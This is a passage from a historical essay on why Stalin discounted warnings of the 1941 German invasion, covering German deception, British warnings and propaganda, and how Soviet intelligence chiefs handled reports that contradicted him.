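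Amayak Kobulov, the head of Soviet state security's Berlin station, recruited Berlings in August 1940 and gave him the code name Litseist, or "Lyceum man". Kobulov had little experience of foreign intelligence, but his brother was one of the most senior men in Soviet state security. Berlings was soon working for the Germans, who called him Peter. Rudolf Likus, an SS officer in Ribbentrop's bureau, supplied the material he was to pass to the Russians. In 1947 a captured Gestapo officer told Soviet interrogators that Ribbentrop and Hitler took a personal interest in this material. As a prisoner, he had reasons to make his story sound important, but other evidence supports the main point, that Berlings was a German agent.

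In a report that reached Moscow in late May 1941, he gave the number of German divisions on the Soviet border as 160 to 200, even higher than Golikov's figure, but said that war was unlikely. According to him, the divisions were there to show that Germany would act if forced to, and Hitler expected them to make Stalin stop intriguing against Germany and, above all, deliver more goods, especially oil.

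This was a clever explanation to give Stalin. Soviet border guards could see the German troops, so a spy who denied they were there would have exposed himself at once. Berlings agreed with the other sources that the troops were there and disagreed only about why. His explanation also gave Stalin something to do, which was to wait for Hitler to demand oil and then bargain.

Harnack and Schulze-Boysen reported to the same Berlin station, so Moscow got its best information about the attack and some of its worst from one office. Moscow could not check either against German orders because, as Kokoshin notes, Soviet codebreakers, unlike the British, had not broken the German ciphers before the invasion.

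### Where did the ultimatum story come from?

The report from Berlings is good evidence that Germans deliberately spread the idea of an ultimatum. Ziemke also treats it as part of the deception. He lists several wrong conclusions that the high command wanted foreign governments to be able to draw. One was that Hitler had not yet decided whether to attack England or the Soviet Union next. Observers who thought England was next could see the eastern build-up as a deception, as protection for the German rear, or as a way for Hitler to extract huge economic and political concessions from Stalin before attacking England.

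Ribbentrop's bureau may not have invented every version of the story. Keitel's guidelines of February and the order of 12 May concentrate on England and include nothing about demands on Moscow, so the ultimatum story seems to have been spread through agents and gossip. It was also an obvious guess, because Hitler had threatened Austria and Czechoslovakia before he marched in. A German official who knew about the troops but not about the directive could easily have assumed that he would do it again. When Schulze-Boysen reported in April that an ultimatum was coming, he may have been passing on a planted rumour or a colleague's honest speculation. The British came to expect an ultimatum too, and the story looked better supported each time another government repeated it.

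### The letters from Hitler

If two published letters are genuine, Hitler also deceived Stalin personally. David Murphy reprints them in *What Stalin Knew* from Russian publications. In Steury's summary, Hitler tells Stalin that he has moved troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal his preparations for invading the British Isles, and he gives his word of honour as head of state that Germany will not attack the Soviet Union. The second letter is dated 14 May 1941, two days after the high command's second deception order.

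Murphy relies heavily on these letters. According to his reviewer in *World War II* magazine (2006), he thinks they explain why Stalin resisted so much evidence, but the reviewer complains that his cursory discussion "raises more questions than it answers". The letters supposedly belonged to a longer correspondence, none of which survives, and nobody has produced the originals. Steury concedes that some may doubt the letters but finds them hard to dismiss out of hand.

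The writer Konstantin Simonov recorded a recollection of Zhukov's that gives some independent support for a letter of this kind. According to Zhukov, Stalin wrote to Hitler early in 1941 about the troops in Poland, and Hitler replied that they were sheltering from British bombing and pledged on his honour to keep the pact. But Zhukov said this in a conversation more than twenty years later, and his account cannot confirm the wording of a letter dated in May.

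The contents of the May letter are themselves a reason for suspicion. In it Hitler warns that some of his generals might provoke a clash on their own initiative, and asks Stalin not to respond if they do. He also says that he will start moving his troops west in the middle of June. The warning about the generals would explain almost perfectly why Stalin asked on 21 June whether German generals had sent the deserter. A skilled deceiver could have written such a letter, but so could a forger who knew what happened later. It is safest not to rely on the texts. The case for a German deception campaign doesn't need them, because the cover stories in them are well documented elsewhere, but Murphy's claim that Hitler's personal word made the difference depends on them.

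### How much did the deception achieve?

Barton Whaley made the strongest claims for the deception in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973). Earlier explanations of surprise attacks, such as Roberta Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor, often held that a mass of irrelevant and contradictory information had hidden the real warnings. Whaley thought that before Barbarossa the Germans had instead reduced Stalin's uncertainty by offering him one clear wrong answer, that an ultimatum would come first. According to a review of the book, he lists 84 warnings that he thinks reached Soviet intelligence, and he argues that a deliberate German campaign led Stalin to misinterpret them. Khrushchev, by contrast, had blamed Stalin's refusal to recognise that Hitler was determined to attack.

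Several historians give the German deception campaign similar credit. Kokoshin calls it unprecedented in scale and sophistication, and largely successful. In *Hitler's Politic of Misinformation before the Attack against the USSR*, Oleg Vishlev uses German documents on the campaign to explain why Soviet leaders were so slow to put the border districts on alert.

In *Double Deception*, Barros and Gregor put more of the responsibility on Stalin. They argue that his wish to avoid war made the German stories credible, and they describe part of the deception as self-inflicted. Steury also thinks the deception campaign encouraged a belief Stalin already held.

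The order of events supports this second view on one important point. Stalin's conviction that Hitler would finish with Britain first came from his old habit of deducing a state's conduct from its interests, not from Haifisch or the "Lyceum man". Many Germans also feared a war on two fronts, so he had good grounds for the belief before anyone in Ribbentrop's bureau thought of encouraging it.

Ziemke's list also counts against Whaley's single answer, because it contains several wrong answers, and some of them contradict each other. If the divisions in Poland were a bluff to fool London, they were not there to extract oil from Moscow. A careful analyst might have noticed that Germany was offering too many explanations.

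Still, a weaker form of Whaley's argument holds. Stalin did not have to choose between the stories, because they all gave him reason to stay calm and wait. The ultimatum story was particularly effective because it gave him something definite to wait for. As long as no demands arrived, he could believe he still had time, even when he accepted every report about the size of the German army on his border.

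The deception probably mattered most in the last two months. Stalin could easily believe that Hitler would not fight on two fronts when there were 34 German divisions in the east. To keep believing it when there were more than a hundred, he needed an explanation for them, and German officials supplied several. He was good at suspecting hidden motives, so he might have found an explanation without their help, but he would not have had a trusted agent in Berlin confirming it.

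## Why did British warnings deepen Stalin's suspicion?

While German officials gave innocent explanations for the troops, the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, tried to tell Stalin their real purpose. Churchill was right about Hitler's intentions, but Stalin already distrusted him. In the same weeks, the British ambassador in Moscow gave Stalin a new reason to think that Britain was trying to manipulate him, and British officials gave him several more before the invasion.

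### Three sentences from Churchill

At the end of March 1941, Churchill read an intelligence report about German tank movements involving about sixty trains. After the Yugoslav government agreed to join Germany's alliance, the Germans began moving three of their five armoured (Panzer) divisions in the region from Romania to Cracow, in southern Poland. They sent the divisions back when a coup in Belgrade overthrew that government. In *The Grand Alliance*, a volume of his war memoirs, Churchill recalls concluding that because Hitler needed those tanks in the Balkans, sending them to Poland could only mean that he intended to invade Russia in May.

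Churchill was less definite at the time. His telegram of 30 March to his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, did not mention May. He wrote that the orders seemed to reveal "magnitude of design" towards both the south-east and the east, and that Hitler would keep "the Bear" waiting a bit.

In the memoir he also credits the report to "our agents on the spot". Gilbert (2011), Churchill's official biographer, explains that it really came from German Enigma messages, which British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading. The catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1941) gives the same origin. Britain would have lost this source if the Germans had found out, so Churchill credited a fictitious agent when he warned Stalin too.

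On 3 April, Churchill sent a three-sentence message to Sir Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador in Moscow, to deliver personally to Stalin. Churchill wrote that he had "sure information from a trusted agent" that the Germans had begun moving the three divisions to southern Poland after 20 March, when they thought they had secured Yugoslavia, and had cancelled the move as soon as they heard of the revolution there. He ended: "Your Excellency will readily appreciate the significance of these facts."

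Churchill made his message to Stalin deliberately cryptic, hoping to make him ponder it. He did not write that Germany would attack the Soviet Union, and he gave no date. He reported only that some German tanks had set off towards the Soviet border and then turned back. Stalin liked to receive facts and a source without anyone's conclusions. Churchill's message nearly matched that preference, but the source he cited did not exist.

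Eden wrote a much plainer commentary for Cripps to use in conversation. It said that Hitler meant to attack sooner or later if he could, and that his war with Britain would not be enough to stop him. This directly challenged Stalin's belief that Hitler would not fight on two fronts. But Eden also wanted Moscow to send material help to Turkey and Greece, and he told Cripps not to imply that Britain itself needed any. The Churchill Archives Centre also lists a telegram of 5 April, possibly the same commentary, which suggests that Stalin should begin defensive preparations and seek allies. Cripps left Eden's commentary out because he was not sure whether it belonged to the message and thought he had already made the same points.

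### The delay

Cripps did not want to deliver the message. On 12 April he replied that he had just sent a long personal letter to Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign commissar, urging the Soviet Union to work with the countries still resisting Germany in the Balkans. He argued that the Soviet government certainly knew about the troop movements already and would not understand why the prime minister was sending such a short and fragmentary comment on them so formally. He called delivery "a serious tactical mistake". Eden thought he might be right, but on 16 April Churchill insisted that the message be delivered, and he asked again two days later.

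On 19 April Cripps sent the text to Vyshinsky to pass on. By Gorodetsky's account, Stalin received it on 21 April, eighteen days after Churchill wrote it. By then Germany had invaded Yugoslavia and forced its surrender, so the news that German tanks had turned back to deal with the country was out of date. An office error kept Churchill from learning of the delivery until 30 April.

In his memoir, Churchill regrets that Cripps did not carry out his instructions properly. He says he cannot judge whether prompt delivery of the warning would have changed anything, but suggests that direct contact with Stalin might have saved much of the Soviet air force from being destroyed on the ground.

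Many historians adopted Churchill's version of events. Gorodetsky (1986), in *Churchill's Warning to Stalin*, names John Erickson and Gilbert among them. Gorodetsky consulted the Foreign Office files and found "obvious omissions" in Churchill's quotation of Cripps's telegram of 12 April. He also disputes Churchill's account that London saw the danger clearly, since until early June British analysts mostly thought the German build-up was meant to pressure Moscow into a deal.

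Gorodetsky's argument is stronger. The warning was three sentences about trains and gave no date, so it probably would not have saved aircraft on the ground in late June, even if Stalin had read it in the first week of April. The delay may have mattered for a different reason, which Churchill does not discuss. Because of it, Stalin received the warning just after a far more alarming document from Cripps.

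### What Cripps threatened

Cripps probably delivered this long memorandum, which nobody in London had authorised, when he saw Vyshinsky on 18 April. Gorodetsky prints the passage that seems to have disturbed the Russians most. In it, Cripps wrote that if the war dragged on, Great Britain, and especially "certain circles" there, might be tempted to end it on terms some Germans had recently suggested. Under those terms, Western Europe would return to its former status and Germany would be free to expand east. Cripps thought the idea might also find support in the United States. He reminded the Soviet government that keeping the Soviet Union intact was "not a direct interest of the British Government" in the way that keeping France intact was.

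Cripps wanted to frighten Stalin into moving closer to Britain. He disagreed with the prevailing Foreign Office view that the pact had ruled out any cooperation with Moscow for the rest of the war, and he thought Soviet fear of a British-German peace was his only effective means of influencing Stalin. Foreign Office officials thought the same fear might instead make Stalin hold on to his arrangement with Hitler even more tightly. Gorodetsky thinks events soon proved them right.

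Stalin had told his entourage that Hitler would have to put out peace feelers to England before he could attack in the east. Now the British ambassador had told him in a memorandum that some people in England might accept an offer. Within days a message from Churchill arrived, hinting at German designs on the Soviet Union and citing an agent whom Moscow could not identify. Anyone who already expected the British to try to drag him into the war could read the memorandum as a threat and Churchill's message as the next step in the same campaign.

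Stalin already distrusted Churchill before the 1941 warnings. Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* notes that Churchill had campaigned in the cabinet in 1927 for breaking off relations with the Soviet Union. When Churchill wrote to Stalin in June 1940 about Germany's growing domination of Europe, Stalin took the letter as an attempt to divide him from Germany. Cripps later remembered that Stalin wanted nothing to do with Churchill and feared above all that the Germans would find out about any correspondence. Steury points out that Stalin had no particular reason to trust either Churchill or Roosevelt.

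Cripps also made predictions that were bound to spread. On 24 April, the German naval attaché in Moscow reported that the British ambassador was predicting war for 22 June, according to the list of German diplomatic papers on ibiblio. Hitler had not yet settled on that date, so Cripps must have been guessing. If a German attaché had heard the prediction, Soviet officials may well have heard it too, which would have given them some reason to see Cripps as a source of the rumours.

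### Hess arrives in Scotland

Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi Party, flew to Scotland on 10 May (Gorodetsky's article gives 12 May) on a peace mission of his own. Hess had helped Hitler with the anti-Bolshevik passages of *Mein Kampf*, and people knew he was sympathetic to Britain. His flight would have looked like a peace feeler to Moscow if it was watching for one.

The British government had not expected Hess and said almost nothing about his arrival. When Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador, went to the Foreign Office, a junior minister, R. A. Butler, followed orders and refused to tell him anything. Meanwhile, newspapers reported that Lord Simon, a leading supporter of appeasement before the war, had been negotiating with Hess, and Maisky concluded that the cabinet was seriously considering an offer. By his own later account, he cabled Moscow that Churchill, Eden and the Labour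 ministers had declared against any negotiations, but that men like Simon wanted to use the opportunity to sound out Hitler.

Sorge also reported from Tokyo that Hess's flight was a last-minute attempt to negotiate peace and that Hitler had agreed to it. Khrushchev recalled telling Stalin that Hess must be on a secret mission to end the war in the west and free Hitler to push east. He remembered Stalin answering, "Yes, that's it. You understand correctly."

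If Stalin really believed this, the flight should have made him more worried about the German army, because by his own reasoning a peace feeler meant that Hitler was thinking of attacking early. But the flight also gave him a reason to keep watching London, since the attack would presumably have to wait for Britain's answer.

British officials saw that the Hess affair was frightening Moscow and tried to make use of it. On 13 May Cripps proposed using whatever Hess revealed to stiffen Soviet resistance to German pressure. He suggested that Britain could increase the Russians' fear of being left alone "to face the music", or encourage them to think that the danger would be less formidable if they faced it now and with others. He preferred to do both.

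In early June the Foreign Office chose a version of this and decided, in effect, to lie about Hess. Its officials told Cripps that they were "putting it about through covert channels" that Hess's flight showed a growing split in Germany over Hitler's policy of working with the Soviet Union. In their story, Hitler would take what he could get from Moscow for now, knowing he would have to break his promises later. By then the Russians would have made vital concessions and lost their potential friends, and they would have to fight Germany alone.

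The warning in this invented story was sound, because Hitler did intend to break his promises. But the officials wanted to discourage Stalin from giving in to German demands, and they used Hess because he frightened Moscow. If Soviet intelligence traced the rumour to London, it had caught the British spreading the kind of story Stalin had always accused them of spreading.

### Cripps goes home

London recalled Cripps for consultations at the beginning of June. His wife travelled with him, and embassy staff and families were leaving at the same time. He also told Vyshinsky, again without authority, that he might not come back. This was a last attempt to stop the Russians from giving in to demands he thought Germany was making. The news agencies carried the story on 6 June, and a Foreign Office official noted that speculation about the reason for the journey "became wild".

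At almost the same time as Cripps left Moscow, the American ambassador in London, John Winant, left for Washington. His departure revived rumours of peace talks, and former president Herbert Hoover was among those who spread them. On 10 June the United States expelled two Soviet assistant military attachés. Maisky then learned that the British government had assigned Simon to question Hess.

Moscow could see Cripps's recall as dangerous in two opposite ways. Britain might be about to make a deal with Germany that left Hitler free to attack in the east. Or the Germans might conclude that Cripps had gone home to prepare an agreement between Britain and the Soviet Union, and attack to prevent it. Hitler had punished Yugoslavia severely in April after it moved closer to Moscow.

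British newspapers encouraged the second idea. The *Sunday Times* wrote that Russia wanted better relations with Britain to head off German aggression. On 12 June Maisky complained to a *Times* editor about what he called Foreign Office propaganda in the previous day's papers. The Foreign Office had indeed briefed the press, without telling Cripps and possibly without telling Eden. Gorodetsky says one can only guess at the motive, but Sir Alexander Cadogan, the department's senior official, wrote in his diary that he hoped the Russians would not sign an agreement with Germany, because he would love to see the Germans use up their strength in Russia.

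Some rumours with a London dateline were not British propaganda. *German Troop Movements* (1941), a short item in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, passed on talk among foreigners in Ankara that Germany and Romania would attack Russia in June. Turkish sources put 100 German divisions on the border in Poland, which was closer to the true size of the eastern build-up than Soviet military intelligence's count. But a reader in Moscow could not easily tell a good rumour from a planted one.

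### The communiqué and Maisky's false date

Cripps reached London on the evening of 11 June. Two days later TASS issued its communiqué, which linked the rumours of war to his return and called them clumsy propaganda.

Gorodetsky reads the communiqué as an answer to the stories about Cripps, meant mainly for Berlin. In his view, Stalin wanted the Germans to know that he was not negotiating with Britain, and hoped they would reply by denying any warlike intentions or offering talks. The evidence is fairly good. Molotov gave the text to Schulenburg, the German ambassador, before the broadcast, and Soviet officials admitted to a British diplomat at the Kremlin on 16 June that press reactions to Cripps's recall had prompted the communiqué. Gorodetsky also thinks that only Maisky could have supplied Moscow with the British press coverage, but this is less certain because TASS had its own representative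 in London.

Maisky gives a different account in his memoirs. He writes that Cadogan gave him detailed information about the German deployment, which he cabled urgently to Moscow on 10 June. When he read the communiqué a few days later, he was astonished and decided that its attack on Britain must be Stalin's answer to Cadogan's warning. In this version all the blame falls on Stalin, who had precise British intelligence and publicly rejected it.

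Gorodetsky shows from British records that the date is false. On 13 June, as TASS was issuing the communiqué, Eden gave Maisky a general warning about the German build-up. Maisky replied that the British were exaggerating it and that he did not believe a German attack was possible. He also accused Eden of letting the press carry sensational stories. But he asked to be given the source and details of the intelligence that evening or over the weekend, and Eden seems not to have noticed how urgent the request was.

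Churchill approved the release of the Enigma material only late on Sunday 15 June, and Cadogan read the details to Maisky on the morning of Monday the 16th, three days after the communiqué. (Gorodetsky gives the date of that Monday as the 15th in one place.) Gilbert still misdates Maisky's telegram to 10 June.

Maisky had reason to hide that he had been sending Moscow the reassuring reports Stalin wanted. He had to be careful because he was a former Menshevik, a member of the Marxist party that Lenin's Bolsheviks had suppressed. An essay published by the International Churchill Society (2024) calls him a wartime "double interpreter" between Churchill and Stalin. In the first half of June 1941 he misread the British, taking their clumsy press campaign as a sign that the warning behind it was empty.

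Cadogan's details changed Maisky's mind, and he cabled Moscow to correct his earlier assessments. On 18 June he sent more information and reported that Cripps was deeply convinced that war was inevitable. According to Gorodetsky, the Kremlin reacted immediately, and on 18 and 19 June Soviet air, ground and naval forces received orders to take precautions. Maisky's telegrams may well have helped, but they cannot fully explain the orders, because Stalin was getting similar reports from Berlin in the same days.

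These details seem to have persuaded Maisky where Churchill's hint and Eden's generalities had not. But the British would not tell him the best reason to believe them, which was that they came from Germany's own signals. Even after the invasion, Gilbert writes, the head of the British military mission told the Russians instead that Britain had a well-placed source in Berlin.

### A motive is not a refutation

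Much of what Stalin suspected about Britain was true. Britain did want the Soviet Union in the war, and Churchill admits in his memoir that a German attack on Russia that spring had seemed to him "too good to be true". British officials planted stories about Hess and briefed newspapers about Cripps. In July, Stalin was still worried that Britain and Germany would make a separate peace. This did not surprise Cripps, who wrote in his diary that the British had tried to make the Russians anxious about one to stop them from going too far in cooperating with the Germans.

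Stalin was wrong to fear that Churchill's government was about to make peace, though Cripps had given him grounds for the fear. He also reasoned badly when he treated Britain's motive as a sign that its warnings were false. The British had an interest in warning him whether or not Germany was going to attack, so he had reason to give their word little weight, but their motive was no evidence that the German divisions were harmless. Britain also had some interest in telling him the truth, because the Red Army would be of little use to Britain if Hitler destroyed it in a few weeks.

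Stalin also held two suspicions about Britain that were hard to reconcile. One was that London was inventing the German threat to drag him into the war. The other was that London was about to make peace and leave Hitler free in the east, in which case Germany was a real threat he needed to prepare for. He concluded from both that he should avoid giving Hitler any excuse to attack.

Stalin could have checked the facts without relying on British testimony. Churchill's message specified how many armoured divisions had moved and between which countries, and the Soviet Union had dozens of agent networks in occupied Poland that could watch the railways.

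Stalin seems to have extended his suspicion of Britain to his own sources. In April, according to Gateway to Russia, he received a report from Prague that Germany would attack in the second half of June. The informant was a German officer working under cover at the Škoda plants. Stalin sent the report back with a note in red pencil: "English provocation. Sort it out!" This is probably the report that the defector Akhmedov remembered, so the wording may not be exact. If the story is broadly true, Stalin blamed the British for a report from his own intelligence service, apparently without any evidence that they were involved.

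The invasion proved the warnings right but did not end Soviet suspicion of Britain. On 22 June, before receiving instructions from Moscow, Maisky asked Eden to assure him that the British war effort would not slacken. Some months later Maxim Litvinov, a former foreign commissar, recalled in Washington that everyone had believed the British fleet was steaming across the North Sea to join Hitler in attacking Leningrad.

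## What did Soviet officials do with reports that contradicted Stalin?

The heads of Stalin's intelligence services knew how he explained away warnings, but they still had to decide what to do with reports from their own agents that contradicted him. David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* follows three of them. Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence until July 1940, argued with Stalin and was shot. His successor, Filipp Golikov, fitted reports to Stalin's views and prospered. Pavel Fitin, at the NKGB, passed the warnings on and kept his post throughout the war. Stalin generally punished honesty and rewarded flattery, but Fitin's career doesn't fit that pattern.

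### Three careers

Proskurov, a bomber pilot who had fought in the Spanish Civil War, took over military intelligence in April 1939. When the Red Army performed poorly against Finland the following winter, Stalin blamed bad intelligence, and Proskurov refused to accept this at a meeting of senior commanders. In June 1940 he warned Stalin that Germany would start preparing to invade the Soviet Union as soon as France surrendered. Stalin removed him from the post the next month.

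In *Stalin's Blindness*, a Washington Examiner review of Murphy's book, Andrew Nagorski presents Proskurov's dismissal as Stalin's reaction to his spies' alarming reports. But the reports Nagorski quotes date from September 1940 and March 1941, after Proskurov was dismissed. The quarrel over Finland probably mattered at least as much.

It is also hard to say exactly why the NKVD shot Proskurov. He had returned to the air force by the time it arrested him, five days after the invasion. It shot him on 28 October 1941, at the age of 34, along with other senior officers. Several of them were air commanders who had never worked in intelligence, so his candour about Germany may have been only one of the reasons. His execution came four months after the invasion, so it could not have frightened anyone into silence beforehand. Golikov had other reasons to be afraid, because Stalin's police had already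 shot several of his predecessors.

Golikov had no experience of intelligence work when he took over. In February 1941, according to the diary of Georgi Dimitrov, the head of the Comintern, Stalin called Golikov inexperienced and naive, and said that an intelligence man ought to be like the devil, "believing no one, not even himself." A month later, Golikov signed a report that advised Stalin not to believe military intelligence's own agents. Nothing proves that the remark influenced him, but it gave him a clear hint about what Stalin wanted.

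Golikov's career survived the invasion. Stalin sent him to London and Washington in July 1941 to lead a military mission, and later gave him command of armies. He became a Marshal of the Soviet Union only in 1961, eight years after Stalin's death.

Fitin owed his rise to the purges. In 1938 the party sent about 800 educated communists to train for state security, which had recalled almost all its station chiefs abroad and arrested many of them. Fitin, one of the recruits, joined the foreign branch that October and was running it by the following May. He held the job until 1946, so it was possible to bring Stalin bad news and survive. Steury writes that Fitin was in disgrace after the war, but in his own memoir Fitin mentions only that he spent five years working on uranium production.

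### The report of 20 March

Golikov's best-known report, dated 20 March 1941, collected what his service had heard about a German attack and the forms it could take. He began by warning that most agents' reports of a possible war that spring came from British and American sources, and that these sources undoubtedly aimed to worsen relations between the Soviet Union and Germany.

He then set out the evidence at some length, including three variants of a German invasion that he thought deserved attention. One came from an anonymous letter sent to the Soviet embassy in Berlin in December 1940, and had the main attack going from Lublin towards Kiev. This was close to what Stalin already expected. In *Канун войны* ("The Eve of War"), the Russian military historian Viktor Gavrilov writes that in October 1940 Stalin had ordered his planners to assume that the main German attack would come from the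 Lublin area towards Kiev. Another variant, from the Kiev military district, included an attack through the Baltic states.

The remaining variant was remarkably good. It came from an agent's report of February 1941, probably from Ilse Stöbe's group in Berlin. According to this report, Germany was forming three army groups to attack towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, and would begin on about 20 May. Hitler's directive did assign army groups to those three directions, and its target date for completing preparations was 15 May. The agent had also learned the names of the three commanders, though each one was attached to the wrong army group:

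| Direction of attack | Commander in Golikov's report | Commander on 22 June |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad | Bock | Leeb |
| Moscow | Rundstedt | Bock |
| Kiev | Leeb | Rundstedt |

This part of the report outlined Barbarossa three months in advance. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably move against the Soviet Union after defeating England or making an honourable peace with it. He also advised treating rumours and documents claiming that war was inevitable that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps even German, intelligence.

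The advice about the spring was literally correct, because Germany attacked in late June. The prediction that Germany would attack only after Britain was out of the war was wrong, and it did more damage because it gave Stalin no reason to worry about the summer either.

A report like this protects the person who signs it. Golikov could show that he had passed on the German plan if war came, or that he had told Stalin to ignore it if war didn't come. But a busy reader gives more weight to the conclusions than to the evidence, especially if they match what he already thinks. Golikov's opening remark also discredited evidence it didn't apply to. The best variant in his report came from military intelligence's own agent, and he gave no reason to think the British were involved.

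### Did Golikov suppress the warnings?

According to a HistoryNet review of his book, Murphy also charges that officials withheld some intelligence from Stalin and altered other reports to fit Stalin's belief that Hitler would deal with England first, especially after Golikov replaced Proskurov.

Golikov himself seems to have confessed to this. *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (Bar-Joseph, 2018) quotes him as admitting in 1965, "I distorted intelligence to please Stalin because I feared him." Bar-Joseph took the quotation from Murphy and doesn't say whom Golikov was speaking to. The admission is more credible because it damages Golikov. But by 1965 Stalin was dead and discredited, and a marshal whose service had misjudged the invasion might have preferred to blame the error on fear rather than poor judgement.

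Gorodetsky is kinder to Golikov, though he agrees that Golikov tended to suppress evidence that did not fit Stalin's ideas about British plots. In his view, Golikov gave Stalin decisive information about the German plans on 20 March and 5 May, and stressed its importance. Gorodetsky's best evidence is the memoirs of Zhukov, who describes Golikov's concern about the German troop movements. Zhukov had no reason to favour Golikov, who had apparently helped supervise a purge of officers in Zhukov's district in 1938, and who presented the case against Zhukov when Stalin turned on him in 1946.

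Even so, the text of the March report does not support Gorodetsky's claim about emphasis, because its conclusions are hard to read as an attempt to alarm anyone. Zhukov thought the report's information was exceptionally important but complained that the conclusions cancelled it out. Gorodetsky was writing in 1989, before Russian editors published the main document collections.

Golikov is easier to defend for his report of 5 May, in which he told the leadership that the number of German divisions near the border had risen from 70 to 107 in two months. His count was too high, but he did not hide the rapid build-up. He still forecast that Germany's next operations would be against the British, in Gibraltar, North Africa and the Near East. Between July 1940 and the invasion, his directorate sent the leadership at least 95 messages about the concentration of German troops.

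Golikov delivered the facts in these two reports and then argued that they were less alarming than they looked. He did not suppress them, whatever he did with others. He also passed on the April warning from Prague, which Stalin sent back marked as an English provocation. An official who got a report back like that would have expected a similar response if he endorsed the next one.

Golikov may also have believed what he wrote. Meltyukhov points out that the material in Golikov's report was contradictory, and that news of supposed talks between Britain and Germany seemed to support his conclusion. Golikov did not know which reports would turn out to be true, and even Murphy acknowledges that Golikov's stations in eastern Europe were sending him false information. An honest analyst with this evidence could have concluded in March that Hitler would finish with Britain before attacking the Soviet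 Union.

An honest analyst would have found it harder to claim that most of the warnings were British or to treat the conclusion as safe. Golikov could have written that the agents disagreed and that the army should prepare for the worst of his three variants. Fear could easily explain why he did not, but so could inexperience or the view of the British he shared with Stalin.

### The report of 17 June

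On 17 June Vsevolod Merkulov, the state security (NKGB) commissar and Fitin's superior, sent Stalin a more urgent report from the Berlin network. Its first point, from Schulze-Boysen in the Air Ministry, was that Germany had completed all its military preparations for an attack on the Soviet Union and could strike at any time. Schulze-Boysen also reported that air force officers found the TASS communiqué laughable and that Hungary would take an active part in the war.

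Some of his other details were less convincing. He said German bombers would first target a power station on the river Svir, Moscow factories that made aircraft parts, and car-repair workshops. A sceptical reader might have wondered why the Luftwaffe would begin a war by bombing car-repair workshops rather than the Soviet air force. Harnack's part of the report was more telling, because he had learned that Germany had already chosen officials to run the economy of the Soviet territory it meant to occupy.

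Stalin wrote his answer on the covering letter. Using a common Russian obscenity about mothers, he told Merkulov where he could send his "source" from the German air force staff, and added that this was "not a 'source' but a disinformer". English translations soften the obscenity to varying degrees, but the insult is well attested because the document survives with Stalin's handwritten note. He attacked only the air force source and did not respond to Harnack's information about the occupation officials.

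Fitin's memory of the meeting that day is weaker evidence. He wrote it down in 1970 for the fiftieth anniversary of Soviet foreign intelligence, when nobody would have wanted to read about the service's failures. By his account, he and Merkulov went to the Kremlin at one in the afternoon. Stalin nodded to them, did not offer them a seat and walked about the room while he asked questions. He said he had read their report, and asked whether Germany was really planning an attack.

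Fitin and Merkulov said nothing. Three days earlier, the newspapers had printed the TASS communiqué declaring that Germany was keeping to the pact. Stalin then asked what kind of man had supplied the information. Fitin answered in detail that the source was a German who was close to them ideologically, worked in the Air Ministry and was very well informed, and that they had no reason to doubt him. After another long pause, Stalin said, "Disinformation! You are free to go."

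Fitin's account agrees with the handwritten note on the main point, that Stalin thought the source was deceiving them. But Fitin also says that the Berlin message named 22 June as the date of the attack. The report Merkulov sent to Stalin gives no date for the attack and warns only that it could come at any moment. After 29 years, Fitin had probably mixed up his memory of the warning with his memory of the invasion five days later. Stalin did reject a correct warning on 17 June, but the document does not show that he rejected the correct date.

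Fitin's account of the silence is easier to believe because it does him no credit. He was sure of his source and went to the Kremlin on 17 June intending to defend the report. When Stalin asked about the source, Fitin defended it. Everything the source had said pointed to a German attack, but when Stalin asked whether Germany was going to attack, neither Fitin nor Merkulov answered. Fitin says they were nervous because any of them could end up in "quite an unenviable position" if Stalin disliked something. Their silence also fit Stalin's long-standing demand for facts and sources without opinions.

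Stalin's verdict also made Fitin doubt himself. He and Merkulov went straight back to their office and telegraphed Berlin, asking for an immediate check of the message. No answer came before the invasion. In the early hours of 22 June, Fitin was still asking himself whether the message could really be disinformation.

### The calendar

The NKGB had one other way to test the report, which was to compare it with the same agents' earlier messages. Fitin's German section did this in a document dated 20 June, called a calendar of the messages from Corsican (Harnack) and Starshina (Schulze-Boysen) about German preparations for war. It covered 6 September 1940 to 16 June 1941. Officers listed the reports in order, with the date and agent for each.

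A simple list like this would have been useful months earlier. Stalin usually received the network's reports one at a time and could find a separate reason to dismiss each. A list could have shown him that two men in different ministries had been describing the same preparations for nine months, from reconnaissance flights to plans for running captured territory. That pattern is much harder to explain as a series of separate German tricks.

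An honest calendar also had to include the network's mistakes, such as predicting an ultimatum that never came. Including them might have given Stalin another excuse to dismiss the warnings, but it could also have helped him see that the agents were much more reliable about preparations than about timing and demands.

There is no sign that Stalin ever read the calendar. The section finished it two days before the invasion and three days after he had called one of its two sources a disinformer. It covered only one network of one service. Nobody had compiled a similar record combining Harnack and Schulze-Boysen's messages with military intelligence's reports from Berlin and Tokyo and the border guards' observations.

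### A letter from Beria

Many popular accounts illustrate the flattery around Stalin with a letter dated 21 June 1941 from Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD. Beria demands that Dekanozov, the ambassador in Berlin, be recalled and punished for bombarding him with false reports of an attack. He mocks the military attaché for claiming that three German army groups will advance on Moscow, Leningrad and Kiev. He ends by assuring Stalin that he and his people firmly remember Stalin's wise prediction that Hitler will not attack in 1941.

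The letter is probably not genuine. It seems to originate in *On the Eve, or the Tragedy of Cassandra*, which the writer Ovidy Gorchakov published in the weekly *Nedelya* in 1988 with the subtitle "a tale in documents", and nobody has produced an original from an archive. Dekanozov was Beria's protégé and, as ambassador, reported to Molotov. The letter also lists the correct warnings one after another and has Beria dismiss each of them, which suggests that its writer already knew Germany had invaded the next morning.

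Gorodetsky mistook the invented *Nedelya* text for an unprecedented release of Soviet material and cited it among his sources for Golikov's warnings. His argument does not depend on it, because he also had Zhukov's memoirs and the work of the Soviet historian Alexander Nekrich. But his mistake shows how easily an invented document can get into serious scholarship when it confirms what people already believe about a dictator's court.

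### Fear and honest error

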